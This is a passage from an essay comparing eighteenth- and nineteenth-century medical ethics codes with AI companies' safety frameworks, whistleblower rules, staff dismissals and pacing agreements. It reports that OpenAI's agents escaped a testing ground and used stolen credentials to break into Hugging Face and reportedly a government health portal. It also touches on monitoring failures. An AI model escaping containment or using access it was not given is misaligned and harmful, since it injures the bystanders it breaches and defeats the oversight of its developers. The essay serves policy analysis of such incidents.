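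Duties to users would still leave out many of the people at risk. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous agents hacked into the technology company Hugging Face and later reportedly breached an Australian government health portal, according to Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*. An organisation that an agent breaks into is a bystander, whether or not it buys anything from the agent's developer. Economists call this kind of third-party harm, which falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, a negative externality. Bad medicine usually harms the patient, but it can also harm third parties. Sharma (2025), a law professor who wants AI engineers to become a licensed profession, gives the example of an incompetent doctor who misses a contagious disease and so contributes to an epidemic.

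The frontier safety frameworks largely address harm to people who are not the company's customers. A criminal who uses a model to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack is a customer who gets what he wants, and the victims are other people. A weak code can therefore benefit both companies and their customers while putting others at risk.

The guild charge changes in two ways when it is applied to a company's code instead of a profession's. First, the victims are different. They aren't customers, so they can't switch to another company. Second, restraining competition is harder to condemn outright, because an agreement among AI companies to build more slowly might protect the public. An agreement on doctors' fees seems much less likely to have protected anyone but doctors.

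### Who can punish a breach

A medical board can now take away a doctor's licence. Professional associations in computing can expel a member, but the member can keep working. A company with its own safety framework writes the rules, is bound by them and, unless the law provides otherwise, judges whether it has followed them. Managers can discipline an engineer who skips a test. If the managers decide to skip it, only the company's board can overrule them, and the board also answers to shareholders.

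The White House accord does not obviously improve on this. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would consult the industry and then name someone to oversee it.

Critics of medical codes complained that doctors were lenient with one another. That complaint also applies to AI companies, and it is more serious there. A medical society could expel a dangerous surgeon with little loss to the remaining members, who might even pick up his patients, whereas a company that enforces its safety code against itself has to delay its own product.

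### Mittelstadt's case against the medical model

By 2019 at least 84 public and private initiatives had issued ethical principles for AI. One review found that many of them converged on the four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. These principles date from the late twentieth century, not from Percival. Philosophers developed them after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, partly because the older professional morality seemed inadequate.

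Brent Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, doubted that ethical principles would work as well in AI as in medicine. The first of four gaps he identified was that AI development lacks a common aim and fiduciary duty.

His second point was about history. Doctors have revised their standards over centuries, often after terrible failures. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no shared account of what a good developer is. They may never see the effects of their decisions, and when something goes wrong, the problem can rarely be traced to one person.

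The third gap was in method. Medicine uses ethics committees, accreditation and precedent to apply its principles to particular cases. AI developers had terms such as "fairness", on which reasonable people disagree, and no proven way to build them into a commercial product.

AI development also lacked legal and professional accountability such as malpractice law and licensing, and a code is unlikely to make up for this. Mittelstadt cited a meta-analysis in which codes had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers moral dilemmas from software work. They found no evidence that the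 ACM's code of ethics influenced the participants' decisions.

That experiment tested whether a document changes individuals' choices. Its result does not apply directly to a frontier safety framework, which is supposed to work through company procedure, for example by requiring a test before a release. The meta-analysis is more relevant, and its findings suggest that a framework nobody enforces is unlikely to do much.

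Mittelstadt also compared AI with medicine as it stood in 2019. Medicine in Percival's time had rival branches and no national register, and it lacked much of what Mittelstadt found missing in AI. According to Sharma, American medical schools in the mid-1800s awarded degrees liberally, and perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write. The AMA adopted its code in roughly those conditions. A group can evidently write a code long before it has the institutions of a profession, and if the critics of the medical codes are right, the code helps it acquire them. The four gaps are good reasons to doubt that AI codes will protect the public, but the charge that a code protects the group that wrote it is just as relevant to AI.

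More recently, *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) disputes part of the argument. It accepts that the likeness between AI and medicine as professions is dubious but denies that the principles depend on it, because they belong to a common morality that applies to all human conduct, including the development of AI. This may justify the principles, but it does not create an equivalent of a medical board for AI. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) still finds a gap between principles and practice, because ethical frameworks rarely give operational detail on tasks such as aligning a model or monitoring it after release.

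Frontier safety frameworks, which did not exist in 2019, partly fill that gap, since a promise to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons is much easier to check than a promise to be fair. But they cover only a few severe risks and do not provide the accountability that Mittelstadt found missing. In *AI's existential crisis*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue that the public, which funds and fuels AI, should demand more from the companies than promises of economic growth.

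### A code that protects its professionals

Strümke and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from medicine. In their example, developers discover that their hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Correcting it may make the product perform worse, and managers may ignore complaints or threaten to replace whoever complains. Society would be best off if every developer refused such work, but a developer who refuses alone risks losing the job, which Strümke and colleagues call a social dilemma. They propose unifying AI development into one profession, with a single code and a mandatory licence for anyone who builds medium-risk or high-risk systems. An employer could then no longer threaten to replace a developer who refused, because the replacement would have to follow the same code.

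They chose medicine as the template because it is important to society and has long experience with codes. In a footnote they concede that the medical system is not foolproof, but add that its codes are arguably the ones that "protect their professionals the best". They mean this as praise, though Berlant had said something very similar about medical codes as an accusation.

Strümke and colleagues want to shield developers from their employers, whereas Berlant objected to rules that shielded doctors from competitors and from the judgement of patients. Both kinds of protection depend on members being able to withhold their work together when nobody else can do it. The staff who resigned from the Manchester Infirmary in 1790 attempted something like this, but failed because other candidates came forward. If a professional code had obliged those candidates to stay away, the old staff might well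 have won, and the hospital would have remained short of doctors. A profession strong enough to refuse to build a discriminatory hiring tool could also refuse changes that merely threaten its members' pay.

Strümke and colleagues would let national organisations of developers write and revise the code. The law would create the licence but would not set the code's content. They worry that large technology companies might capture these organisations. They say much less about the developers' own interests, and cite the view that society will reject a professional code that does not serve the public. The AMA did not revise its 1847 code until 1903, so such rejection can take decades.

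*Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?* (Ní Fhaoláin and Hines, 2020) also proposes a regulated "AI Architect", who would certify a system as trustworthy and could lose accreditation for certifying it wrongly. The surgeon Dana Suskind called for an oath in a magazine essay, *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say* (2025). Baker, who thinks Percival's numbered duties improved on oaths, would probably see a new oath as a step backwards.

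Sharma's version is the most developed, and she takes the guild charge seriously. She wants engineers to owe a duty to third parties as well as clients, which would address the problem of strangers. She borrows the idea of personal responsibility from civil engineering. After walkways at a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people, the engineers' professional body held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. An AI engineer who gave final approval to a product would likewise be responsible for everything from the training data to the safety tests.

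Sharma also wants courts to judge engineers by the customary standards of their field, as they judge doctors. This would protect careful engineers from juries that do not understand the work. But it could protect careless engineers too if the whole field were careless, because the customary standards would then be low.

She calls the guild charge "professional protectionism" and admits that medicine has been guilty of it, through low standards, weak discipline and needless barriers to entry. Her remedies include lay members on the licensing board, a separate government agency to enforce the standards, and the use of antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrain competition by agreement or to monopolise a market. These remedies are sensible, but each takes some control away from the profession, so the scheme looks less like the self-regulation that Strümke and colleagues admired the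 better they work.

### Whether AI developers are a profession

By the usual tests, AI developers are not a profession. They need no licence to build a model, and they have no common training. Sharma finds that very few AI degrees require courses in safety, security or ethics, and *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) cites a 2023 survey across 20 countries in which few practitioners had any formal education in ethics. It is also unclear who would belong to such a profession. Strümke and colleagues acknowledge that AI teams often include people who already have another profession with its own association.

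Developers also have no duty to a client that overrides their employer's orders. Corrêa and colleagues quote interviews from three Finnish healthcare start-ups, where one answer about responsibility was "Our responsibility is to keep the project on schedule". Three small companies are weak evidence about the industry, but researchers had picked healthcare because they expected more attention to ethics there.

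In an interview with Davey (2017), *Towards a Code of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence with Paula Boddington*, the philosopher Paula Boddington said that professional codes assume practitioners have reasonable control over what they provide. A structural engineer cannot excuse a collapse by saying he did not know the building would fall, but AI developers often do not foresee what a model will do. Boddington said they should at least tell people how much they know, how much they don't, and what the risks are. AI developers may therefore have to promise tests and honest reports in their codes, while engineers can promise a sound building.

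The charge that Percival's code protected doctors can be adapted to a company's safety code, but it has to identify who benefits. A doctor in private practice who followed Percival's rules also collected the fees they protected. In an AI company, engineers do the work and shareholders own the business, so a safety code that protects the company's income does not necessarily protect an engineer who objects to a release. Mittelstadt recommended licensing the developers of high-risk systems, but he also warned that professional codes direct attention towards unethical individuals and away from unethical businesses.

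An organised profession of AI engineers might well become a guild, but it might also be one of the few groups able to resist the companies from inside. The Infirmary's doctors could quarrel with their trustees because they earned their living from private patients. Most engineers depend on a salary from the company they would be defying. Sharma told Gosier that professional standing would let them dissent from an order without having to resign.

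## Rules about disclosing errors and criticising colleagues

Several articles in Percival's code restrict what a doctor may reveal about another doctor. They support much of the charge that the code protected doctors, because patients and trustees can't act on mistakes they never hear about. An engineer at an AI company may be in a similar position if she can refuse an order without losing her job but can't tell anyone outside the company why she refused.

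### Complaints that stayed among doctors

Percival made the doctors of a hospital guardians of one another's honour, so no physician or surgeon was to reveal anything that happened in the hospital if it might injure a colleague's reputation. The only exception, set out in the next article, was for a doctor with a complaint, who had to take it to the hospital's other physicians and surgeons before he made any charge, public or private. They would judge whether he had reasonable grounds and decide what to do.

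Read literally, this article delays a public charge but does not forbid it. A surgeon whose colleagues had heard his complaint and done nothing might still have gone to the newspapers, but Percival did not say that he could, and he left the choice of measures to the colleagues. He did not mention the trustees here, although they elected the hospital's doctors and needed to know if a doctor was dangerous.

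The rule also has an innocent explanation. The Infirmary's staff had carried on part of their quarrel in 1790 through a published letter, and patients gain nothing when their doctors attack one another in print. Doctors who compete for the same wealthy families also have a motive to spread rumours. A patient who leaves a good surgeon because of a false story is worse off, so it makes sense for somebody to check a complaint before it spreads.

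That explanation fits the article on disputes less well. When doctors could not quickly settle a disagreement, other doctors were to arbitrate, and neither the subject of the dispute nor the decision was to reach the public. Percival gave two reasons, neither of which concerned patients. Publicity might injure the individuals, and it could "hardly fail to hurt the general credit of the Faculty". Many of these disputes would have been about money or precedence, which patients could safely ignore. But Percival included differences of opinion as well as of interest, so a dispute over whether a treatment had killed someone would presumably have stayed private too.

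These articles, together with Percival's rule against general charges of selfishness, left a hospital doctor able to say very little in public about bad practice. He could not call the profession greedy, and could name a greedy colleague only after his other colleagues had heard the case.

### Percival's rules for finding mistakes

Under Percival's code, a doctor in private practice was normally to stay out of a colleague's case and not ask meddling questions or drop hints about the treatment. But he had a duty to step in if an ignorant practitioner was deceiving a trusting patient, or if neglect or rashness was putting a life at risk. He had to be sure of his facts and his motives, and his objection had to rest on practical experience, not on a difference of theory. He would normally speak in confidence to the other doctor first, and could then tell the patient or the family if necessary.

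This is a sensible procedure for raising an alarm. It gives the doctor in charge a chance to explain or correct himself, and its last step is to tell the patient, who is the person at risk and in private practice could hire someone else. Percival's hospital chapter offered nothing comparable. A complaint about a surgeon there went only to the other doctors, so patients who could not pay had less protection than those who could.

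Hospital patients might have gained more from Percival's two kinds of record. One was a register of rare, curious or instructive cases and operations, which only the hospital's own physicians and surgeons could read. The other was a set of tables, divided by season, which counted deaths as well as cures. Percival did not say who could read the tables, but he thought the results would interest the community at least as much as they interested physicians. They would show, for instance, how epidemics rose and fell and which trades damaged people's health.

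The tables might also have embarrassed the hospitals. Percival expected doctors to compare the tables with their private results, find that patients with certain diseases did very differently in the two settings, and investigate why. He quoted another writer's warning that patients who stayed long in a hospital would almost inevitably pick up its "inbred disease". Percival concluded that doctors should refuse to admit people whom a hospital stay would probably kill, a humane rule that would also have improved the hospital's figures.

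Percival's tables had no column for the doctor's name, so a reader could have learned that too many fever patients were dying, but not that one surgeon lost twice as many patients as his colleagues. The closed register might have shown this, except that each doctor wrote up his own cases. There is still a good argument for keeping such a register closed, because a surgeon will probably write more honestly about a failed operation if only other surgeons will read his account. If the hospital had published the tables and kept the register private, outsiders could have seen how well it was doing overall while its doctors learned from particular failures. Neither record would have helped much against a bad doctor whose colleagues chose to protect him.

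For private practice, Percival relied on the physician's conscience. After an important case, and especially after a death, the physician was to review every step of the treatment, including the doses and their timing, and admit any error to himself. Good intentions would excuse the error as long as he learned from it. The rule is attractive, but it did not require him to tell the family or another doctor. If he misjudged the cause of death, nobody could correct him, and other doctors could go on to make the same mistake.

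### What the AMA kept

The American Medical Association's 1847 code kept most of Percival's rules on silence but dropped most of his rules for finding mistakes. It repeated his ban on meddling in a colleague's case but left out the duty to intervene when a life was in danger. It also left out the outcome tables and the review of fatal cases.

The AMA went further than Percival on consultations. It required its members to keep all discussions in a consultation secret, to share the credit or blame equally, and never to suggest afterwards that any part of the treatment had gone ahead without their agreement. A doctor who had argued against a treatment that proved fatal was therefore supposed to let the family believe he had supported it. The AMA also kept disputes between doctors private, partly because it thought the public could not understand the points of ethics and etiquette involved.

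Yet the same code, which kept members' mistakes from the public, required doctors to expose the injuries that quacks caused. One could defend this difference by arguing that quacks did more damage. It is harder to argue that members had colleagues to restrain them, because the AMA wrote in its opening article that a physician faced "no tribunal other than his own conscience" for carelessness or neglect.

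### Secret remedies and medical patents

Percival told doctors not to dispense secret nostrums, remedies whose composition the seller does not disclose, even if they had invented them. This rule could cost doctors a good deal of money. He argued that if a nostrum worked, concealing its composition was inconsistent with beneficence, because other doctors could not use it to help their own patients. If only the mystery made it valuable, he argued, the seller was either ignorant or a fraud.

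The AMA extended the rule to other people's nostrums and told doctors not to give certificates endorsing them. It also forbade members from holding a patent on any medicine or surgical instrument.

The ban on patents needs a separate justification, because an inventor has to publish how an invention works in return for the sole right to exploit it for a limited time. Percival's objection to concealment therefore does not apply to patents. (The "patent medicines" of the nineteenth century were mostly unpatented. Their makers owned the brand name and could keep the recipe secret.) The AMA said only that holding a patent was derogatory to professional character.

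Under the ban, a surgeon who designed better forceps could not charge other surgeons for using the design. He lost income, and their patients presumably got the benefit sooner. The other surgeons gained too, and the ban may have discouraged some doctors from inventing anything. But a profession that cared only about its members' incomes is unlikely to have chosen this rule, so the rule is better evidence against the guild charge than anything the AMA wrote about the dignity of medicine.

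The campaign against nostrums is harder to judge. Their makers sold directly to the public, and a family that treated itself with them did not pay for a doctor. The AMA approved of medicines whose composition was known and whose makers advertised them only to doctors. The campaign made little progress in the nineteenth century, but by 1920 drug makers were directing nearly all their advertising at physicians, who then prescribed the drugs. Patients were safer when somebody knew what was in the medicine, but doctors also gained control over who could get it. Percival's argument supports making the composition known but not keeping the advertisements from patients.

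Most of the leading AI models are secret nostrums by Percival's standard. Their developers do not publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a full account of how they trained it. The comparison fails for models with dangerous abilities. Other doctors could use the recipe for a good medicine to treat their patients. But if a company published the weights of a model that can help someone build a weapon, it could not take them back, and users could remove the safeguards. The comparison works better for safety methods. When a company finds a better way to detect that a model is misbehaving, the public is safer if its rivals use the method too. A company that kept the method secret to gain an advantage would be doing roughly what Percival condemned.

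### Non-disparagement terms and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned, which for some was most of what they owned. The agreement also barred signers from revealing that it existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

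These terms were harsher than anything in Percival's book. A doctor who ignored Percival and called the profession selfish might have annoyed his colleagues, but he would not have lost his savings. Percival also published his rule, so anyone who read *Medical Ethics* in 1803 could see that doctors were supposed to speak well of the profession and could give their praise less weight. Before May 2024, people outside OpenAI had no such warning about its former employees, and could easily have assumed that those who stayed silent were satisfied with the company.

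In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They said employees should be free to go public if no adequate channel existed.

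The signatories accepted limits on disclosure. Companies could protect trade secrets, and once a good channel existed, employees should try it before going public. This is close to Percival's procedure for a private patient in danger, in which a doctor normally begins with the person responsible and tells those at risk if that fails. OpenAI's exit terms were closer to his rule on disputes, which kept the outcome from the public.

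### What companies publish about warnings and incidents

Companies have since put more of their rules in writing. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, with an anonymous hotline for employees. That month, Anthropic promised in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously, and that no non-disparagement clause would prevent anyone from raising safety concerns. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has since introduced some protection for whistleblowers and some duties to report incidents.

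An internal channel has the same weakness as Percival's rule on hospital complaints. The people who receive the warning may be the people it is about, or may work for them. An anonymous hotline protects the employee who calls it but does not oblige anyone to act. Outsiders cannot tell from the policy whether it works. Companies could help by publishing each year, without names, how many safety concerns employees had raised and what was done about each one. Such a report would be a modern version of Percival's outcome tables and would reveal no trade secrets.

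Companies do sometimes disclose serious incidents. OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. A break-in at another company would have been hard to keep quiet, but OpenAI still allowed far more scrutiny than Percival's rule on disputes would have.

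The disclosure may have left out important warnings from employees. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Relying on The New York Times, they said that two employees had warned executives months before the breach that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, and that the executives had replied that the tests needed to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings on 31 August, when it answered an earlier letter from Greg Casar, the Texas representative who led the group.

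OpenAI was more forthcoming about its improvements. It announced that its new monitors, in a replay of the incident, had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This is useful, but it is also what a company would want to publish. Whether executives had ignored a warning matters at least as much, because better monitors will not help if the company overrules the people who read the alerts. If the lawmakers are right, a company can be quite open about an accident and still say little about who foresaw it.

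### The dismissals of October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that the company told her it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not disclose what the violations were or link them to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

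The three researchers gave more detail. Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, answered several allegations:

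- Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies as they stood, at a time when the company was still working out its rules for an unprecedented investigation.
- Balesni had been working with people outside OpenAI on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, so that humans can still catch them misbehaving. He had done so in discussion with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
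- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

They also denied leaking material for a September press article about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They said the article had undermined their work on getting companies to agree on limits.

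According to reports later in the month, Constantin writes, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones before dismissing them and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at another safety organisation, Redwood Research. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

An empty chat is not evidence that anyone leaked anything, because many people routinely use disappearing messages for privacy. Still, a company with dangerous technology can reasonably worry that such messages prevent it from checking what its staff told an outsider. Wang's explanation is specific enough for OpenAI to check against its own records, whereas OpenAI's account gives outsiders almost nothing to check. The researchers' account is therefore easier to assess, but it is not necessarily true. They have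 their reputations to defend, and OpenAI may hold evidence that it has not shown.

OpenAI and the researchers disagree mainly about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were. Korbak and colleagues describe policies that were changing during the investigation and conduct that had seemed normal a month earlier. If OpenAI is right, it enforced a known rule that other employees can follow to avoid trouble. If the researchers are right, their former colleagues cannot tell which conversations with outside experts might get them fired.

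The three safety researchers said that their dismissals had already made people afraid to speak. They are not neutral judges of this, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. But even if OpenAI had good grounds in all three cases, employees who see the three leave suddenly, without a public explanation of what they did wrong, could reasonably decide to say less to outside evaluators.

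### When secrecy protects the public

OpenAI could reply that it must control information strictly because leaks could hurt people. An attacker could exploit knowledge of where a company's monitoring is weak, and a detailed account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen could serve as instructions. The dismissed researchers do not dispute the general point, since Balesni removed sensitive details before he shared anything. A rule requiring companies to publish everything would be dangerous.

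Doctors owe their patients secrecy, a duty the AMA extended beyond the end of treatment. Hardly anyone regards this as self-protection, because the secret belongs to the patient. Under Percival's rule on disputes, by contrast, the doctors who decided to keep the secret were also the ones it protected. An AI company is in a similar position when it alone decides which facts about its accidents are too dangerous to release. It may decide honestly, but the same document can contain both a real security risk and an embarrassing mistake, and the company has an obvious reason to withhold both.

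A company could help with this by showing an independent body the full record of an incident and publishing a version without the technical details. The body could then confirm that the company had removed only hazardous material. Percival's trustees could have done something similar by reading the doctors' decisions on complaints in confidence. For such a review to work, the company must not choose what the reviewers see, and its employees must be able to answer their questions without fear. The dispute over Korbak's conversations with METR matters so much because a company that can punish its staff for what they tell an investigator can influence the investigation without withholding any documents.

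Time limits can also show whether secrecy has a public purpose. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The delay gives time to protect users, and the deadline stops the vendor from hiding the flaw indefinitely. A company could handle many AI incidents the same way, for example by describing a gap in its monitoring after closing it. Percival set no date after which the public could learn how a dispute between doctors had ended.

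Some secrets should not expire. A method for making a pathogen more dangerous will still be dangerous in ten years, and a patient's medical history remains private. But a company can withhold such a method and still report that its model produced it, when this happened and whether anyone had warned about it. An independent check matters more when a secret is permanent, because the public will never get to examine it.

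OpenAI's silence about the dismissals is hard to justify on these grounds. Employers often decline to discuss why someone left, partly to protect that person's privacy, but the three researchers have published their own accounts and OpenAI has publicly accused them of misconduct. Some of the evidence may be sensitive, such as the contents of the executive's email, but OpenAI could show it in confidence to an outsider whom both sides trust. The lawmakers have asked what the researchers shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. The company could answer at least the last question without revealing anything hazardous.

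The researchers also asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Even a strict written rule would be an improvement, because an employee who has to guess what she may say will probably say as little as possible. If she knows that she may discuss test results with METR but not the details of a model's design, she can still help an investigator.

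## Agreements on fees and on the pace of development

A cartel is a group of sellers who agree to charge more, or to sell less, than they would if they competed. Most cartels are secret, but Percival proposed something very like one in a published code of ethics, which made it dishonourable for a doctor to undercut his colleagues. Some AI companies now propose to limit how fast they develop AI, and they also give an ethical reason.

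### Percival's rules on fees

Percival wanted the doctors in every town to adopt a general rule on what patients should pay, and to follow it as a "point of honour". He argued that an average fee was too low for the rich, who often sent for a doctor without needing one, and too high for people of modest means, who were reluctant to call a doctor they could not pay decently. He gave no figures, but he seems to have wanted fees that rose with the patient's wealth.

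In a later article, Percival told wealthy physicians not to advise affluent patients for free. He argued that doing so injured their colleagues, because medicine could survive only as a "lucrative" occupation and each waived fee came out of the "common funds" that supported it. The phrase "common funds" is odd, because the money still belonged to the patient. In effect, Percival was asking wealthy physicians not to undercut the town's other doctors, who would otherwise have had to lower their fees or lose their best patients.

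Percival also wanted doctors to give free treatment to poor clergymen, junior officers with little money and one another's families, and he condemned "avaricious rapacity". One could therefore defend his fee rules as a way to have the rich pay for everyone else's care. Competition would threaten that arrangement, because doctors would undercut one another for rich patients until none had a surplus to spend on the poor.

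But neither article on fees obliges a doctor to spend the surplus that way. The economist Reuben Kessel argued in 1958 that American doctors who charged according to income were behaving like a monopolist who charges each customer as much as that customer will pay. He pointed out that organised medicine had fought prepaid health plans that charged members the same regardless of income. If doctors had mainly wanted to help people of modest means, they would have had little reason to oppose such plans.

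The AMA's 1847 code repeated both of Percival's rules almost word for word but left out his explanation about rich and poor patients, which might have justified the instruction to agree on fees.

### Spectacles, lawyers and engineers

Percival's fee rule is hard to test directly, but economists have better evidence about bans on advertising, a related restraint on competition that stops sellers from publicizing low prices.

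In 1972 the economist Lee Benham compared what Americans had paid for spectacles in 1963. Buyers paid about $33 on average in states that banned advertising and about $26 in states that allowed it. The price in the strictest states was more than twice that in the most permissive. These bans were state laws, so a professional code without legal force might have had a weaker effect.

In 1980 staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US agencies that enforce antitrust law, tested an objection that opticians and optometrists could raise, that cheap spectacles come with careless eye tests. Trained investigators posed as patients and bought examinations and glasses in cities with different advertising rules. Prices were lower where optometrists could advertise, and the prescriptions and glasses were about as accurate. In 1984 the economist John Kwoka analysed the examinations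 and found that optometrists who advertised gave shorter ones. Optometrists in the same cities who did not advertise gave longer ones than those in cities that restricted advertising, so average quality did not fall. Some patients paid less for a quicker test, which many of them may have preferred.

American courts began to apply antitrust law to the professions in the same decade. In 1971 the Goldfarbs, a Virginia couple buying a house, wrote to 36 lawyers to ask what they would charge to check the title. Nineteen replied, and none would charge less than the county bar association's minimum fee. The Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that the minimum fee was price-fixing and that learned professions have no general exemption from antitrust law. The lawyers' minimum fee is the closest modern counterpart to Percival's common rule.

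The FTC brought its case against the AMA in December 1975. It objected to the AMA's ethical restrictions on advertising and seeking patients, and to contract rules that barred doctors from underbidding one another or accepting pay well below the usual fees in their community. The FTC ruled against the AMA in 1979 but let it keep guidelines against false or deceptive advertising. An appeals court upheld most of the order in 1980. In 1982 the Supreme Court split four to four, which left the order standing but set no national precedent.

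Public safety was the whole defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), though it did not decide either of the cases above. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss price until a client had chosen one of them. A client who disliked the price could go to another engineer and start again, but could not ask several for bids and compare them. The society argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to cut corners, making buildings and bridges dangerous.

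The Supreme Court rejected this argument without deciding whether it was true. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, rests on Congress's judgement that competition benefits the public, including in quality and safety. A group of sellers therefore cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition in their trade is harmful, though they may ask Congress for an exemption.

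In 1999 the Court was more lenient toward a professional code. It held, by five votes to four, that a lower court had been too quick to condemn a dental association's limits on advertising. Part of its reasoning was that patients find it hard to judge claims about dentists. The decision concerned whether the limits reduced competition at all, and it did not revive the engineers' argument that safety can justify reducing competition.

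### A worked example

The engineers' argument can be correct as economics even though it fails in court. Suppose demand for a product is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold, and each unit costs 20 to make.

If many firms compete, they undercut one another until the price falls to 20, which only covers their costs, and they sell 80 units. The most eager buyer would have paid almost 100 and the last one just 20, so buyers as a group gain ½ × 80 × 80 = 3,200.

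If the firms form a cartel, they choose the quantity that maximizes their profit, (P − 20) × Q, or 80Q − Q². They sell 40 units at a price of 60, for a profit of 40 × 40 = 1,600. The buyers' gain falls by 2,400, to ½ × 40 × 40 = 800. Of that 2,400, 1,600 goes to the firms. The other 800 is a net loss to society, because the firms do not make 40 units that buyers value at more than they cost to make.

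If each unit also does h of harm to third parties, competition is worth 3,200 − 80h to society as a whole and the cartel 2,400 − 40h. The cartel sells half as many units, so it does 40h less harm. It is the better outcome when 40h exceeds 800, that is, when h exceeds 20.

| Harm per unit (h) | Total gain under competition | Total gain under the cartel | Cartel's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 | 2,400 | 1,600 |
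| 20 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 40 | 0 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 60 | −1,600 | 0 | 1,600 |

The firms' profit is the same in every row, so an investigator who saw only their accounts could not tell whether they were robbing their customers or protecting the neighbours. Critics who show that a restraint is profitable therefore haven't yet shown that it serves the firms at the public's expense. But the firms would want the cartel even if h were zero, so their enthusiasm for restraint is no evidence that their product is dangerous.

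A cartel is also a clumsy way to deal with harm. The best quantity is 80 − h, where the last buyer values a unit at exactly its full cost, including the harm. The cartel sells 40 whatever h is, which is the best quantity only if h is 40. At h = 30, a tax of 30 per unit, or a law that made firms pay for all the harm they caused, would bring competing firms to the best quantity, 50. The total gain would be 1,250, compared with 1,200 under the cartel. The firms would make no extra profit, so companies that ask for a tax or law of this kind are easier to believe.

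Doctors can hardly use third-party harm to defend an agreement on fees, because medical treatment often benefits third parties. Someone who recovers from typhus, for example, stops infecting other people. If each unit of treatment brings outsiders a benefit of 10, the net loss from the cartel rises from 800 to 1,200. Spectacles probably benefit third parties too, since everyone on the road is better off when drivers can see. The engineers had a much stronger case, because a collapsing bridge kills people who never hired an engineer. AI companies may have an even stronger one if their models are as dangerous as some of their leaders believe.

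### One company's delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. StanislavKrym (2026) reposted the passage about the delay on the discussion forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

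A single company cannot do what the cartel in the example does. If one of many competing firms halves its output, the others can make the missing units for the same 20 each. Buyers still get 80 units at a price of 20, and outsiders suffer as much harm as before. AI companies are not interchangeable, so a leader that holds back may slow development until a rival catches up. But Anthropic could not expect to raise prices much by delaying its own model while its competitors kept building theirs.

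The delay may not have helped the public much either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the industry has to slow down enough to get safely through the most dangerous part of AI development. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, put the announced delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026) reported the result in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*: dangerous capabilities arrived a median of two to three days later. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic delayed one training run but carried on with the rest of its research. At that rate, delaying pretraining by two to three weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by about one day.

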